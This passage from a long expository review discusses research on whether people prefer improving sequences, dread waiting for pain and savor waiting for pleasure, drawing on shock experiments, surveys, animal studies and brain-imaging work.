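The preference for improvement gets less support from studies of money than from studies of visits and dinners. Frederick and Loewenstein asked 181 Princeton undergraduates to compare two payment schedules for a year-long medical study. One laboratory offered $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year. The other offered $1,000 now, and the students filled in the later payment that would make the two offers equally good. Anyone who liked rising payments for their own sake, and ignored interest, would have written less than $2,000. Only 4 students did, and the average answer was $2,711.

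At 5% interest, the break-even answer is $2,050, so students with a mild liking for improvement could still have answered above $2,000. But the students asked for an extra $1,711 later in return for giving up $1,000 now, a return of 71%, so if they liked improvement, their impatience was much stronger.

Read and Scholten (2012), in *Tradeoffs Between Sequences*, also found no sign of a preference for improvement when people chose between pairs of payments with no stated source. They propose that people add up the payments and treat the total as arriving on a single average date. This could explain the hidden-zero effect, in which people are more willing to wait two months for $30 instead of taking $10 today when the description of each option includes the $0 it pays on the other date.

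In Read and Scholten's model, a payment of zero shifts an option's average payment date toward the date of the zero. With a parameter value close to their estimates, "$0 today and $30 in two months" counts as about a month and a half away instead of two months. "$10 today and $0 in two months" counts as about half a month away instead of immediate. The gap between the options falls from two months to about one, so waiting for the $30 seems like less of a drawback.

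The zeros add no money, and the dinners at home added nothing to the students' evenings. In both cases, describing the same options more fully made people more patient. Read and Scholten can explain the effect for money without assuming that anyone likes improvement, but their averaging rule does not yet cover dinners.

They call their decision to leave improvement out of the model "more pragmatic than principled", and accept that improvement may have to be included for other outcomes. They also consider the evidence from other outcomes ambiguous. For example, a wish to spread good things out could explain why a small majority put the French dinner last.

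Loewenstein and Sicherman's museum visitors preferred rising payments more strongly when the money was described as a wage. This fits the idea that different descriptions bring different considerations to mind, although people may also prefer rising wages because a raise can bring pride.

### The reasons people give

If people build their preferences from considerations, the reasons they give should reveal some of those considerations. Frederick and Loewenstein cite several studies, including Read and Powell's *Reasons for sequence preferences* (2002), in which thoughts about contrast helped to explain why people preferred improving sequences.

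Contrast is a doubtful reason, however, because people often expect to feel it and then do not, as Novemsky and Ratner found with jellybeans. Frederick and Loewenstein mention a 1942 study in which people heard ten short pieces of classical music, and how much they liked each piece did not depend on the one before. Frederick and Loewenstein also doubt that someone eating foie gras would compare it with a dinner at home 30 days earlier. On their account, pairing two events in a question invites people to imagine emotions they may never have, so the preference is both a product of the question and a mistake about feelings.

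Different people may also rely on different considerations when they answer the same question. According to *Taking the Biggest First*, older people were more likely to want the biggest event sooner, especially when the event was receiving money. They also reported relying more on reason and experience and less on emotion, which helped explain the age difference. But such reports are weak evidence of how people decide, since people may give the reasons that best justify an answer they already have.

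### Pigeons, monkeys and television

Animals cannot be influenced by the wording of a question, so they can be used to test whether the preference depends on words. Andrade and Hackenberg (2012), in *Saving the Best for Last?*, let four pigeons choose between sequences of four equal portions of food. The gaps before the portions lengthened from 5 to 30 seconds in the worsening sequence and shortened from 30 to 5 in the improving one. Both sequences took 60 seconds, not counting the time spent eating. The pigeons preferred the worsening sequence in all eight comparisons. Earlier experiments with rats had the same result.

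Four people then made similar choices, with 30-second clips of television shows as the reward, and they preferred the worsening sequence in five of six comparisons. On a questionnaire afterward that included the choice about the aunt and the friends, they preferred as a group to see the aunt first. Andrade and Hackenberg conclude that people may decide differently when choices are real and repeated than when they are imaginary and made only once.

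The two tasks differ in more than method, though. Only the frequency of the clips changed, not their quality, and each of the first three arrived sooner in the worsening sequence than in the improving one. Impatience alone would lead people to choose the worsening sequence. Andrade and Hackenberg had also excluded five of the 11 people they recruited for not clearly preferring a clip after 5 seconds to one after 30, so the rest were bound to be impatient about clips. Someone impatient for clips could still want to get an unpleasant weekend over with.

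Monkeys provide a better comparison, because different methods have produced opposite preferences in the same species. In *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, Blanchard, Wolfe and colleagues (2014) gave three rhesus monkeys a sequence of five squirts of juice, then let them choose between repeating it and taking a familiar sequence of five equal squirts. The monkeys valued a rising sequence of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 units more than a flat one with the same total, and the flat one more than the falling sequence.

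The monkeys also preferred 2, 2, 2, 8 to 2, 2, 2, 8, 1, although the second contains more juice. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that the monkeys remembered the latest squirts best and gave them too much weight. If so, the monkeys may have wanted as much juice as possible and misjudged how much they had just had, without caring about order.

In *Get It While It's Hot*, Jung and Kralik (2013) let four rhesus monkeys take four foods one at a time, in any order, until none were left. The foods were a peanut half, a fruit-flavored sweet, a food pellet and a piece of puffed rice. Separate choices between pairs showed that every monkey liked the peanut best, and they took it first in 87.5% of trials on average. They could see the remaining food throughout, but they could not be told that nobody would remove it, so they may have taken the peanut first as a precaution.

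Jung and Kralik suggest that animals judge a finished sequence by looking back, which favors a good ending, but build a sequence by looking ahead one item at a time, which favors a good start. The results fit this explanation, but the studies also differed in the food, the timing and the amount of training. In an earlier study, monkeys given ready-made sequences of different foods preferred the better food first. Blanchard and colleagues think those monkeys may have had too little practice to understand the task.

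### Thirty headaches over eight years

Frederick and Loewenstein had people build their own sequences. They asked 100 Pittsburgh residents awaiting possible jury duty to divide 30 films, 30 half-hour massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. In a second study, 90 MIT undergraduates divided 20 headaches, 20 massages and 20 sushi dinners over five years. An improving sequence of headaches has more of them early on.

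| Group and event | Declining | Flat | Improving | Average in first year | Even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors: films | 19% | 55% | 26% | 3.9 | 3.75 |
| Jurors: massages | 34% | 46% | 20% | 4.8 | 3.75 |
| Jurors: headaches | 27% | 39% | 34% | 6.4 | 3.75 |
| Students: headaches | 12% | 32% | 56% | 7.8 | 4 |
| Students: massages | 27% | 61% | 12% | 5.0 | 4 |
| Students: sushi dinners | 37% | 55% | 8% | 5.9 | 4 |

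About half the sequences were flat, and improving and declining ones were equally common, at about a quarter each. The potential jurors could not spread 30 events evenly over eight years, so Frederick and Loewenstein counted nearly even sequences as flat. The most common answer was four events a year for seven years and two in the eighth.

They think the task encourages people to divide things equally. It also makes the tradeoff obvious, because every massage someone saves for 2008 is one they cannot have in 2001. A person choosing between two ready-made sequences can overlook this.

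How people allocated massages was almost unrelated to how they allocated headaches, with correlations of 0.03 among the jurors and 0.05 among the students. If a single discount rate governed both, the people who took their massages early would have put their headaches off. Particular experiences seem to matter more. Students who had received a professional massage put an average of 6.0 of the 20 massages in the first year, compared with 4.1 for those who had not. Students who had recently eaten sushi left fewer of the dinners for the last year.

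Although improving and declining sequences were evenly balanced overall, preferences differed between pleasures and pains. Among the students, 56% brought headaches forward and only 12% put them off. Few students saved massages and sushi dinners for later, and more brought them forward. The jurors agreed less about headaches. On average they put 6.4 in the first year and 5.8 in the last, so some evidently wanted to delay the pain as long as possible.

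The students put 7.8 headaches in the first year but only 5.0 massages. People may have written larger numbers in the first blanks out of habit, but that cannot explain this difference, because it would bring every kind of event forward. In both studies, people moved headaches forward significantly more than they moved pleasures back, which Frederick and Loewenstein take as a sign that dread is stronger than savoring. At least for pains, then, some of the preference for improvement remains even when the method makes equal division the easy answer.

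This is a problem for the view that the question creates the whole preference, because the question had the same form for headaches and massages. A general liking for improvement doesn't explain it well either. People with such a liking would both bring their headaches forward and save their massages for later, but the two allocations were almost unrelated. Dread is a better explanation, because someone can hate waiting for a headache without getting much pleasure from waiting for a massage.

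## Do people feel the dread they act on?

The students who crowded imaginary headaches into the first year had a good reason if waiting for a headache is itself unpleasant, but not if they only expected it to be. To tell which, researchers need to measure what a person chooses, how much distress that same person expects to feel while waiting, and how much they then feel.

Most experiments measure only what people choose. Clayton McClure, Dewhurst and Anderson distinguish anticipated emotions, which people expect to feel if an event occurs, from anticipatory emotions, which they feel now as they imagine it. They note that the two have rarely been compared directly. Someone who chooses to have a pain sooner to escape dread has to forecast an anticipatory emotion, sometimes months ahead.

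The word "dread" can also mislead, because it doesn't always refer to a feeling. In *Social discounting of pain*, Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) use it to mean choosing the sooner pain, and take no position on why people choose it. By that definition, anyone who asks for the earliest available dental appointment counts as dreading the dentist, even if they feel no dread.

### Shocks, bitter drinks and racing hearts

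In 1969 Walter Mischel, Joan Grusec and John Masters asked adults when they would rather undergo several unpleasant experiences, including an electric shock and a very bitter drink. People generally wanted them immediately rather than days or weeks later. According to *Waiting is painful* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2022), the three psychologists explained this by arguing that "waiting for an aversive outcome is itself aversive". Testing that explanation requires evidence about how people feel while they wait.

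Some of the evidence is physical. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013), in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, cite studies in which people knew how long they had to wait for a shock. Their heart rate and skin conductance, which increases with sweating, rose roughly exponentially just before the shock. In other experiments, a signal that a shock was coming made animals work less vigorously for rewards. The rats that chose an immediate shock over a delayed one may have been escaping a similar state.

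These reactions show that people feel dread and don't merely report it on questionnaires. But a pounding heart just before a shock can explain only some choices. It gives people no reason to prefer a week's wait to a month's, because they will have it at the end of either.

### More voltage to avoid the wait

Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread*, scanned people's brains while they waited for electric shocks to the foot. In part of the experiment, they had nothing to decide. They also chose between shocks that differed in strength and delay. Many preferred to get the shock over with quickly, and almost a third accepted a higher voltage to shorten the wait. Berns called these people extreme dreaders, and called those who would not accept more pain to avoid waiting mild dreaders.

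The extreme dreaders accepted more pain to shorten the wait, which is better evidence than the price people put on an imaginary shock. As they waited, activity also rose faster than in the other participants in the back of the pain matrix, a network of brain areas that respond to pain. This happened even when they had no choice to make, so it wasn't a by-product of making or justifying a decision. According to Story and colleagues, a model in which each moment of waiting adds the same disutility also fitted both the choices and the activity in several of these areas better than a model without dread.

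However, the scans do not show how bad the wait felt. Some of these areas register touch and other bodily sensations, and they can become more active when a person concentrates on part of the body. Berns thought that extreme dreaders paid more attention to the foot about to be shocked, and that dread was therefore partly attention and not simply fear or anxiety. Constant attention to the foot may be miserable or merely distracting.

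The scans also don't measure the wait and the shock on a common scale. An extreme dreader chose well if the extra waiting would have been worse than the extra voltage. A faster rise in brain activity doesn't show which was worse, so comparing them requires people's own ratings of both.

### Choosing more pain a third of the time

Story and colleagues studied waits of up to about 15 minutes in 35 people. They adjusted the electric current so that each participant rated the strongest stimulus about 6 out of 10 for pain. On every trial, participants received a five-second burst of shocks to the left hand, which was mild unless an earlier choice had made it severe. On about half the trials, participants chose between two severe bursts, which differed in the number of shocks and came between 4 and 51 trials later. They always received the burst they chose.

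The later burst was more painful in half of the choices and less painful in the other half. Someone who cared only about the pain would therefore choose the later burst half the time and never accept the larger pain. Someone who always chose the sooner burst would accept the larger pain half the time. Story and colleagues excluded two people who rated even the strongest shocks as mild. The other 33 chose the later burst only 29% of the time and accepted the larger pain on about a third of choices.

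The average conceals large differences between people:

| Pattern of choices | People |
|---|---|
| Always chose the sooner burst | 8 |
| Tended to hurry pain | 12 |
| Ignored the delay | 7 |
| Tended to defer pain | 4 |
| Hurried pain over short delays but deferred it over long ones | 2 |

Story and colleagues left the first eight people out of their modeling because their choices did not show how much extra pain they would accept. Without them, the share of later choices rises to just under 40%, so these eight, a quarter of the participants, account for more than half of the overall preference for sooner pain. The seven who ignored the delay either felt little dread or gave it no weight. They were not choosing at random, since they took the less painful burst 88% of the time.

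It is unclear how much distress people avoided by hurrying. Severe bursts occurred on about half of trials, so a person who got one over with still had many more to wait for. Story and colleagues assume that the dread of each burst adds to the dread of the rest. But if waiting for ten bursts feels about as bad as waiting for nine, people who accepted extra shocks to hurry one of them avoided very little distress.

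### How dread builds

Story and colleagues also used the choices to infer how dread grows over a wait. In their dread models, the disvalue of a future pain includes both the pain itself, which counts for less the later it comes, and the dread beforehand. The table compares four models using illustrative numbers. An immediate pain has a disvalue of 100, and each trial of delay reduces this by 10%. Constant dread adds 10 units of disvalue per trial. Rising dread adds 18 units on the last trial before the pain, 16.2 on the one before that, and 10% less for each trial further back.

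| Model | Now | 5 trials | 10 trials | 20 trials | 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dread | 100 | 59 | 35 | 12 | 1 |
| Constant dread | 100 | 109 | 135 | 212 | 401 |
| Rising dread | 100 | 133 | 152 | 170 | 179 |
| Rising dread that is itself discounted | 100 | 118 | 105 | 61 | 13 |

If dread stays constant during the wait, even a small pain becomes unbearable when it is far enough away. If dread rises as the pain approaches, the disvalue levels off with longer delays, because the extra waiting adds only trials on which the person feels little dread. If people also discount future dread, the disvalue peaks and then falls, so they want the pain either now or in the distant future.

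The model that best fitted the group's choices was one in which dread rises as the event approaches and people don't discount it. People became more inclined to choose the sooner burst as the gap between the options grew to about 20 trials, but wider gaps made no further difference. A model in which any wait is equally bad, however long it is, did better than one with no dread but worse than one with constant dread. In Loewenstein's model, dread also rises, but people discount it. Only two people, the ones who reversed their preference, clearly chose as that model predicts.

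To test longer delays, Story and colleagues asked 30 other people to imagine a painful dental appointment, either today or up to 237 days away, and told them the timing would not affect their teeth. People chose the later appointment 38% of the time. Of the 30, 15 tended to choose earlier pain, 12 showed no clear preference and 3 tended to choose later pain.

None of the 30 participants clearly reversed their preference as the delay grew. This counts against Loewenstein's explanation of why dental patients change their minds, which depends on such a reversal. But the reversal may only occur at delays longer than eight months, or real patients may delay for other reasons, such as hoping that they won't need treatment.

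These models describe how much weight people give to a wait when they choose. A person who wrongly expects to feel rising dread would make the same choices as one who really feels it.

### How much dread would justify hurrying?

When a pain is brief, even a little dread can make it worth choosing a worse pain sooner. One choice in the dental study was between a 15-minute appointment today at 60% of the worst imaginable dental pain and a 15-minute appointment in 32 days at 46%. Going today meant 14 extra points of pain for 15 minutes. On the additive theory of Kahneman and colleagues, that is as bad as a total of 15 minutes of worry at 14 points, spread over the 32 days, so someone who expects to worry more than that should go today.

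If the sooner burst is two points more painful on a 10-point scale, that extra pain, which lasts only five seconds, would be outweighed by distress averaging more than one-sixtieth of a point over ten minutes. The shocks were even shorter than the burst.

Hurrying is therefore easier to defend than it looks, provided that worry and pain belong on the same scale and that duration counts in full. Someone who thinks intense pain matters more than a long period of mild unease would require more dread to justify hurrying. The small amount of dread involved also makes a forecasting error hard to detect, because ordinary changes in mood can easily hide it.

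### Describing the shocks as relief

Each person in the shock experiment chose between the same shock options in two sessions. Story and colleagues described each option as a number of shocks added to the usual minimum in one session, and as a number removed from a maximum in the other.

People chose the sooner burst 73.7% of the time when the wording emphasized pain and 67.3% when it emphasized relief. The relief wording therefore weakened the preference but didn't reverse it, a much smaller effect than in the ketchup study, where pricing did reverse the preference. Nine people shifted clearly toward waiting under the relief wording, and all nine otherwise hurried pain, at least over short delays.

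If the word "relief" makes the wait less unpleasant, people had less reason to hurry and were right to change their choices. If it changes only how they think about the options, at least one set of choices was mistaken. In the best-fitting model, the choices shift because dread builds at a different rate, but the model was fitted only to the choices, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

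### Losses, embarrassment and worse pains

*Feelings of dread and intertemporal choice* (Harris, 2012) found that most people preferred to postpone losses of money and property. Many wanted to get pain, embarrassment and social rejection over with immediately, while some wanted to defer them as long as possible. People who hurried one of these experiences tended to hurry the others too, but this tendency was unrelated to how soon they wanted rewards, so hurrying pain is not just the opposite of impatience for pleasure.

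*Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* finds that expecting a loss is more unpleasant than expecting a gain is pleasant, which makes it puzzling that people postpone losses. Story and colleagues (2020) point out that the effects of losing money usually last longer than a brief pain, and that people can invest the money in the meantime. Discounting may therefore outweigh dread. But some people do hurry losses. When Sun and colleagues asked students to choose between losing a sum immediately and losing the same sum later, the students chose the immediate loss on 41% of questions.

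Sun and colleagues found that people were less likely to hurry worse events, even though worse events might be expected to cause more dread. They asked students to imagine a loss or pain and mark when they would take it on a line running from now to a year away. When the loss was 10 yuan, 46% wanted it immediately, but only 11% did when it was 10,000 yuan. Similarly, 54% wanted an injection immediately, compared with 27% for a tooth extraction. Dread made up 55% of the reasons they gave about the injection and 38% of those about the extraction. For the extraction, more of them mentioned preparing themselves mentally or wanting to avoid the pain.

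The dread models cannot easily explain why people would put off a pain when it is made worse, because they assume that a pain twice as bad causes twice as much dread. Many of the students chose a longer wait for the extraction, even if they expected to dread it more. People may therefore get small pains over with to avoid dread but put off large ones because they cannot face them.

### Two weeks before a presentation

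Brain scans and choices don't show how people say they feel during a wait. In *Pain Now or Later*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2015) followed 31 psychology postgraduates who had to give a ten-minute presentation worth 80% of their course grade. The students rated six emotions every evening for the last 14 days and again an hour before the presentations began. Anxiety, worry, stress and fear increased as the day approached, while happiness declined and anger stayed about the same.

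People can therefore feel distress for days before an unpleasant event, and the distress rises as the event approaches, which is what the best-fitting model of the shock choices assumes. This limits how much distress a person avoids by having the event sooner. If the presentation is in one week instead of two, the student avoids the milder week but still goes through the worse one.

Sun and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that people forecast such distress accurately and that hurrying is therefore not an error in this respect. The students giving presentations made no forecasts and could not choose the date. The forecasts came from other students, who explained when they would want an imaginary operation or exam. Sun and colleagues themselves mention research in which students expected a spring break to produce stronger feelings, both good and bad, than it did.

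They also asked 256 undergraduates how much pain, mental and physical, a 40-volt shock would cause in total. One group gave average ratings of 6.0 for a shock now and 8.6 for a shock in a week. The other group gave average ratings of 6.5 for a shock in one week and 7.7 for a shock in two weeks. Both groups expected the later shock to be worse, and people who expected a larger difference preferred the earlier shock more strongly.

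But both groups rated a shock in one week, and their averages were 8.6 and 6.5, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The dread of waiting a week should not depend on when the other shock would come, so these ratings are poor forecasts of how much distress people would feel. People probably used them to show which option seemed worse.

In the 2022 study, Sun and colleagues changed people's forecasts directly. Students imagined having a tooth pulled in five days without anesthetic, then copied out two descriptions of the wait, one about lying awake and growing more frightened and the other about enjoying the remaining days and having time to prepare. Those who copied the frightening description first expected a more unpleasant wait than those who copied it second (7.5 versus 6.7 on a 9-point scale). Afterward, they were more inclined to hurry three of five unrelated events (losing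 100 yuan, embarrassing themselves in front of classmates and doing badly in a competition). The order of copying did not reliably affect when students wanted a hornet sting, the only physical pain among the five.

This suggests that expected dread can influence choices, but it doesn't show that people predict their dread accurately, because copying a paragraph about a tooth doesn't make waiting to lose 100 yuan more unpleasant.

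Harris came closer to the relevant comparison by examining how actual and hypothetical dread develop over time. The results were consistent with dread explaining the choices in the earlier studies. This supports the idea that people choose to get pain over with sooner to avoid a real feeling, but the evidence would be stronger if the people who made that choice were also the ones who felt worse while waiting.

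Uncertainty may also account for some of the distress. *Dread of uncertain pain* (Huang, Shang and colleagues, 2017) used one cue that was always followed by a shock and another that was followed by a shock half the time. People reported more anxiety about the unpredictable cue, whereas Jevons had expected uncertainty to weaken such feelings. Some of the presenters' distress may therefore have come from not knowing how well they would do, a problem that would be much the same at any date.

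### Attention, distrust and unfinished business

People may want to get a pain over with so that it stops distracting them, even if waiting causes them little distress. In the 2015 study, two-thirds of students did not want an exam postponed by three days. Of the reasons they gave, 26% were about distraction from other things and 21% were about anxiety and stress. But among those who wanted the imaginary operation within a day, anxiety was a much more common reason than distraction. In a later experiment, Hong-Yue Sun and others found that people were more likely to want a bad event over early when they had something demanding ahead, such as an English oral exam.

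Attention also affects dread. In *Beliefs and Utility* (2016), later revised as *Attention and Dread* (2024), Falk and Zimmermann told people they had a 50% chance of receiving a series of 30 painful shocks, starting in 15 minutes. People could learn the outcome immediately or after 12 minutes, and knowing it would not help them avoid the shocks. Most wanted to know immediately, but far more were willing to wait when they had a distracting activity. Falk and Zimmermann suggest that people delay the news to keep their minds off the shocks.

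If dread depends on attention, people are most likely to overestimate it when the wait is long. Someone choosing a dental appointment is thinking about the dentist and may not realize how rarely they will do so over the next eight months. Kahneman and Sugden's focusing illusion would produce this error. A person waiting for the next shock in a laboratory has little else to do and may well think about it throughout the wait. People therefore probably forecast dread more accurately over minutes than over months, although none of these experiments tests this directly.

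A weaker explanation is that people distrust the delay. They might suspect that a later pain will be worse than promised, or that they will be less able to cope with it. But in Story and colleagues' shock experiment, people repeatedly received the shocks they had chosen at the time they had chosen, and they could not finish the session sooner by taking the severe bursts early. For imaginary pains and losses, uncertainty more often favors waiting, because the bad event may never happen. Exams are different because many students worried that they would forget what they had revised or that others would prepare better.

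Some people may simply dislike leaving things unfinished. But in the 2022 study, a dislike of procrastination made up only 3% or 4% of the reasons people gave for when to have a pain.

### What a decisive experiment would measure

A decisive experiment would offer people a real choice between a stronger pain soon and a weaker one later. Before learning which they would get, they would predict their feelings at several points during each wait, using a single scale for worry and pain. The experimenters would then follow some people's choices and assign the others a date at random. Otherwise, only people willing to wait would wait, and their calm would be poor evidence of what the others were trying to avoid.

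During the wait, people would report their mood at unpredictable moments, and so would a similar group with no pain ahead, as a baseline. Questions about the coming pain might cause dread, so some people should answer only general questions about their mood. A task that requires concentration would show whether waiting takes up attention even when it causes little distress. The waits should range from minutes to months, because dread of a distant event may depend on how often people think of it.

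For each option, the experimenters would add any distress above the baseline to the pain itself. If people who wanted to hurry suffered more in total when they had to wait, they were right to hurry. If they predicted a miserable wait but felt much as usual, they made a forecasting error. If they correctly predicted a calm wait but still chose the stronger pain, neither dread nor a mistaken forecast of it can explain their choice.

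## Do people enjoy waiting for pleasures?

Anticipation gives people a reason to delay a kiss only if they enjoy the wait. Researchers have found clear signs of distress in people waiting for shocks and presentations, but have had more trouble finding equally strong pleasure in people waiting for something good.

One likely reason is that such waits are both pleasant and frustrating. A child in the week before a birthday enjoys imagining the presents but hates not having them yet. In *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*, Hardisty and Weber (2020) call this frustration impatience, using the word for a feeling rather than a low weight on later outcomes. Impatience counteracts the savoring of a good event. People dislike both imagining a bad event and waiting for it, so those feelings add up. In three main studies and twelve supplementary ones, they found that anticipation was strongly negative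 for bad events but only weakly positive for good ones.

In *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, Dawson and Johnson (2026) credit the idea that looking forward to something is both pleasant and unpleasant to a 2004 paper by Stephen Nowlis, Naomi Mandel and Deborah McCabe on delays between choosing something and consuming it. They also cite evidence that most people want to learn a lottery's result sooner when the prize is larger. If savoring were the stronger feeling, a larger prize should make people happier to wait.

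### Asking about the kiss again

Hardisty, Shane Frederick and Weber repeated part of Loewenstein's kiss survey for a paper in Hardisty's thesis, *Temporal Discounting of Losses*. They asked 103 people at a Harvard laboratory how much they would pay for a kiss from their favorite film star tonight, and how much for one in three days. Only six would pay more for the later kiss, and only one of those mentioned the pleasure of looking forward to it. Loewenstein's students had offered 78% more on average for a kiss in three days, but a few very high answers can raise an average even if most people would rather not wait.

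A similar question about something unpleasant had a very different result. About two-thirds of 56 Michigan undergraduates said they would rather eat nine mealworms today than nine next week. More than half of that group still chose nine today over eight next week.

Hardisty, Frederick and Weber then asked other people to list good or bad events that they would like to have sooner, or would like to have later. The participants rated how they would feel about waiting a week for each one.

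| Events people listed | Would dislike the wait | Neutral | Would like the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, preferred sooner | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Good, preferred later | 22% | 14% | 64% |
| Bad, preferred sooner | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| Bad, preferred later | 63% | 18% | 19% |

Overall, people expected to dread 69% of the bad events but to savor only 38% of the good ones. The 38% may be too high for ordinary life, because the researchers specifically asked some participants for good things they would rather have later. The table also shows that people can usually name pleasures they would like to wait for, so savoring does exist but depends heavily on the event.

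In a larger study, 169 people rated twenty events, and the wait for each, on scales from −100 to 100. The wait ranged from three days to five years, depending on the participant.

| Event | Waiting for it | The event itself |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day holiday | 28 | 75 |
| Nice restaurant meal | 28 | 59 |
| Kiss from a film star | 22 | 46 |
| Receiving $50 | 13 | 66 |
| Winning the lottery | 6 | 83 |
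| Paying a $50 fine | −27 | −39 |
| Painful dental procedure | −53 | −63 |
| Twenty electric shocks | −58 | −66 |

On average, people rated waiting for a good event at 18 and waiting for a bad one at −45. The lottery win was the best event on the list but had the least pleasant wait of the good events. This fits the idea of mixed feelings, since someone who has won a fortune may find it very hard to wait for the money. It does not fit well with Loewenstein's model, in which a better event always brings more savoring.

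The averages exaggerate how much savoring and dread differ in strength when people do feel them. Good events that people expected to savor had an average rating of 57, and bad events that they expected to dread averaged −65. Most of the asymmetry therefore came from how often people expected each feeling, and from good events they expected to dislike waiting for.

Dread might also be stronger than the pleasure of anticipation because the bad events are worse than the good events are good. To check this, Hardisty, Frederick and Weber showed 62 people pairs of one good and one bad event and asked whether they would accept both together. In 128 cases the person was unsure, which suggests that the two events roughly balanced. In these pairs, the wait for the good event was still rated only 24 on average, compared with −57 for the bad one. Loss aversion can't easily explain this gap, because people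 who give losses extra weight would already have done so when judging the pair.

But all of these ratings are forecasts. The scale also asked people how much they would like "the feeling of waiting", and the instructions in the larger study gave the example of waiting at a red light. This may have made people think more about the delay than about what they were waiting for. *The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting* (2019) provides better evidence, from six studies with 1,077 people. The researchers measured people's emotions while they anticipated or remembered an event. These emotions helped explain why people discount future gains more than future losses. The researchers ruled out two other explanations, loss aversion and how often people thought about the event.

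### Concert tickets and laptops

Researchers can test whether people enjoy waiting by asking how happy they are while they wait. In *Waiting for Merlot*, Kumar, Killingsworth and Gilovich (2014) prompted 2,266 adults through their phones at random times of day to rate their happiness from 0 to 100 and say whether they were thinking about something they planned to buy. If they were, they described the purchase, and independent raters then judged whether it was an experience, such as a concert or a holiday, or a material good, such as a television.

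People were thinking about a future purchase at 19% of the prompts. Those thinking about an experience were 2.4 points happier than those not thinking about a purchase. When Kumar and colleagues compared each person's answers only with their own other answers, the difference fell to 1.2 points, and chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.07). Thinking about a material good made almost no difference in either comparison.

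The study, which looked at ordinary purchases in everyday life, suggests that savoring is mild. Someone who spends a tenth of their waking time looking forward to a concert, and is 1.2 points happier while doing so, gains an average of 0.12 points over the day. Some of this gain may not come from savoring, since a good mood can bring a holiday to mind and planning a trip may be enjoyable in itself.

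The difference between experiences and goods may come from impatience. In another study, Kumar and colleagues asked 97 Cornell students to think of a purchase they would make soon and to rate the wait from −4 (extremely unpleasant) to 4 (extremely pleasant). The average was 2.6 for experiences and 1.4 for goods. Those thinking about goods also described their anticipation as less like excitement and more like impatience. Both kinds of wait were pleasant on average, a more positive result than Hardisty, Frederick and Weber's. Kumar's students were thinking of things they had chosen to buy, whereas Hardisty's participants were rating events from a list.

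Kumar and colleagues also collected 149 news stories about people waiting in line. Crowds waiting for an experience tended to be in a better mood, and some sang or played games. Most of the bad behavior, including riots and smashed windows, came from crowds waiting for goods. Reporters may be more likely to cover a riot over a discounted television than a quiet line for one, so the stories are weak evidence of how waiting usually feels.

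These findings support using a kiss or a French dinner as an example of savoring, since both are experiences. They give less reason to think that people enjoy waiting for money or possessions.

### When good news makes waiting better

Savoring may also depend on how a person learns that something good is coming. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, 2016) proposes that surprising good news makes the wait that follows more enjoyable. The proposal is meant to explain why people and animals want to know early whether they will get a reward, even when they can't use the information.

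In earlier experiments, some pigeons preferred a 50% chance of food to certain food if the wait was long enough and they learned at once from a signal whether the food was coming. Some of them pecked excitedly after the signal that food was coming, but were much quieter when waiting for food that had always been certain.

The model starts from Loewenstein's. Suppose a signal shows that a brief reward worth R will arrive after a wait of T. The value of the signal is:

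Value = η × R/(ν − γ) × (e^(−γT) − e^(−νT)) + R × e^(−γT)

The first part is savoring and the second is the reward itself. The formula is the same as Loewenstein's for a very brief event, with η (eta) in place of his vividness, ν (nu) in place of his δ and γ (gamma) in place of his discount rate r. Loewenstein treats vividness as fixed, but in the new model it depends on the news:

η = η₀ + c × |prediction error|

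The prediction error is the value of the future after the news minus the value the person expected just before it. The constant η₀ is the ordinary strength of savoring, and c determines how much a surprise adds. The bars mean that only the size of the surprise matters, so bad news amplifies dread just as good news amplifies savoring. The boost lasts for the whole wait.

A simple case shows why the boost is necessary. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of a treat, and savoring a treat they were sure to get would be worth 10 units over the wait. If they don't find out in advance whether they will get it, they savor it at half strength, which is worth 5. If they do find out, they have a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of nothing, which also averages 5, so they should not care whether they know. But if good news makes savoring 50% stronger, finding out is worth half of 15, or 7.5. A longer wait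 increases this advantage because there is more time to enjoy the news, at least until discounting outweighs the extra time.

The result changes if missing the treat would be unpleasant. If the dread of getting nothing is also worth 10 units, and bad news also makes it 50% stronger, the gain and the loss cancel out and the person is indifferent again.

### Find out now or keep it secret

Iigaya and colleagues tested the model on heterosexual men, using pictures of attractive women as rewards. They chose pictures because people can enjoy them as soon as they appear but cannot spend money during an experiment. In one experiment, 14 men had a 50% chance of seeing a picture after waiting between 2.5 and 40 seconds. They could choose an option that told them immediately whether a picture was coming or one that told them nothing. Neither option changed the odds or the wait.

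The men had no clear preference when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but at 20 or 40 seconds they preferred to know. Another 31 men showed the same pattern when the length of the wait varied from trial to trial.

The model fitted these choices best if the men disliked getting no picture about as much as they liked getting one. In the fitted model, dread was concentrated in the last few seconds of a wait, while savoring began earlier. The two roughly canceled in short waits, and savoring outweighed dread in long ones. Savoring was therefore stronger relative to dread here than in the surveys, but getting no picture is only a mild disappointment, unlike a shock or a tooth extraction.

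In *The value of what's to come*, Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues (2020) gave 39 men a similar task in a brain scanner. This time the chance of a picture varied from 5% to 95%, and the men chose between options labeled "Find out now" and "Keep it secret". Again, they chose to find out more often when the wait was longer.

The scans matched three parts of the model:

- Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in valuing things, followed the predicted rise and fall of savoring during the wait. It fitted savoring better than it fitted the expected value of the picture.
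- Activity in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine cells matched the prediction error when the news arrived, especially when the calculation included savoring as well as the reward.
- The hippocampus, which is involved in memory and imagining the future, responded to the size of the surprise. It also stayed more active throughout the wait after good news than when the men had no news.

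The hippocampus and the prefrontal area also appeared to work together more closely in men whose choices implied a larger boost, although the correlation was modest (0.37). Iigaya and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus links the surprise to the savoring that follows.

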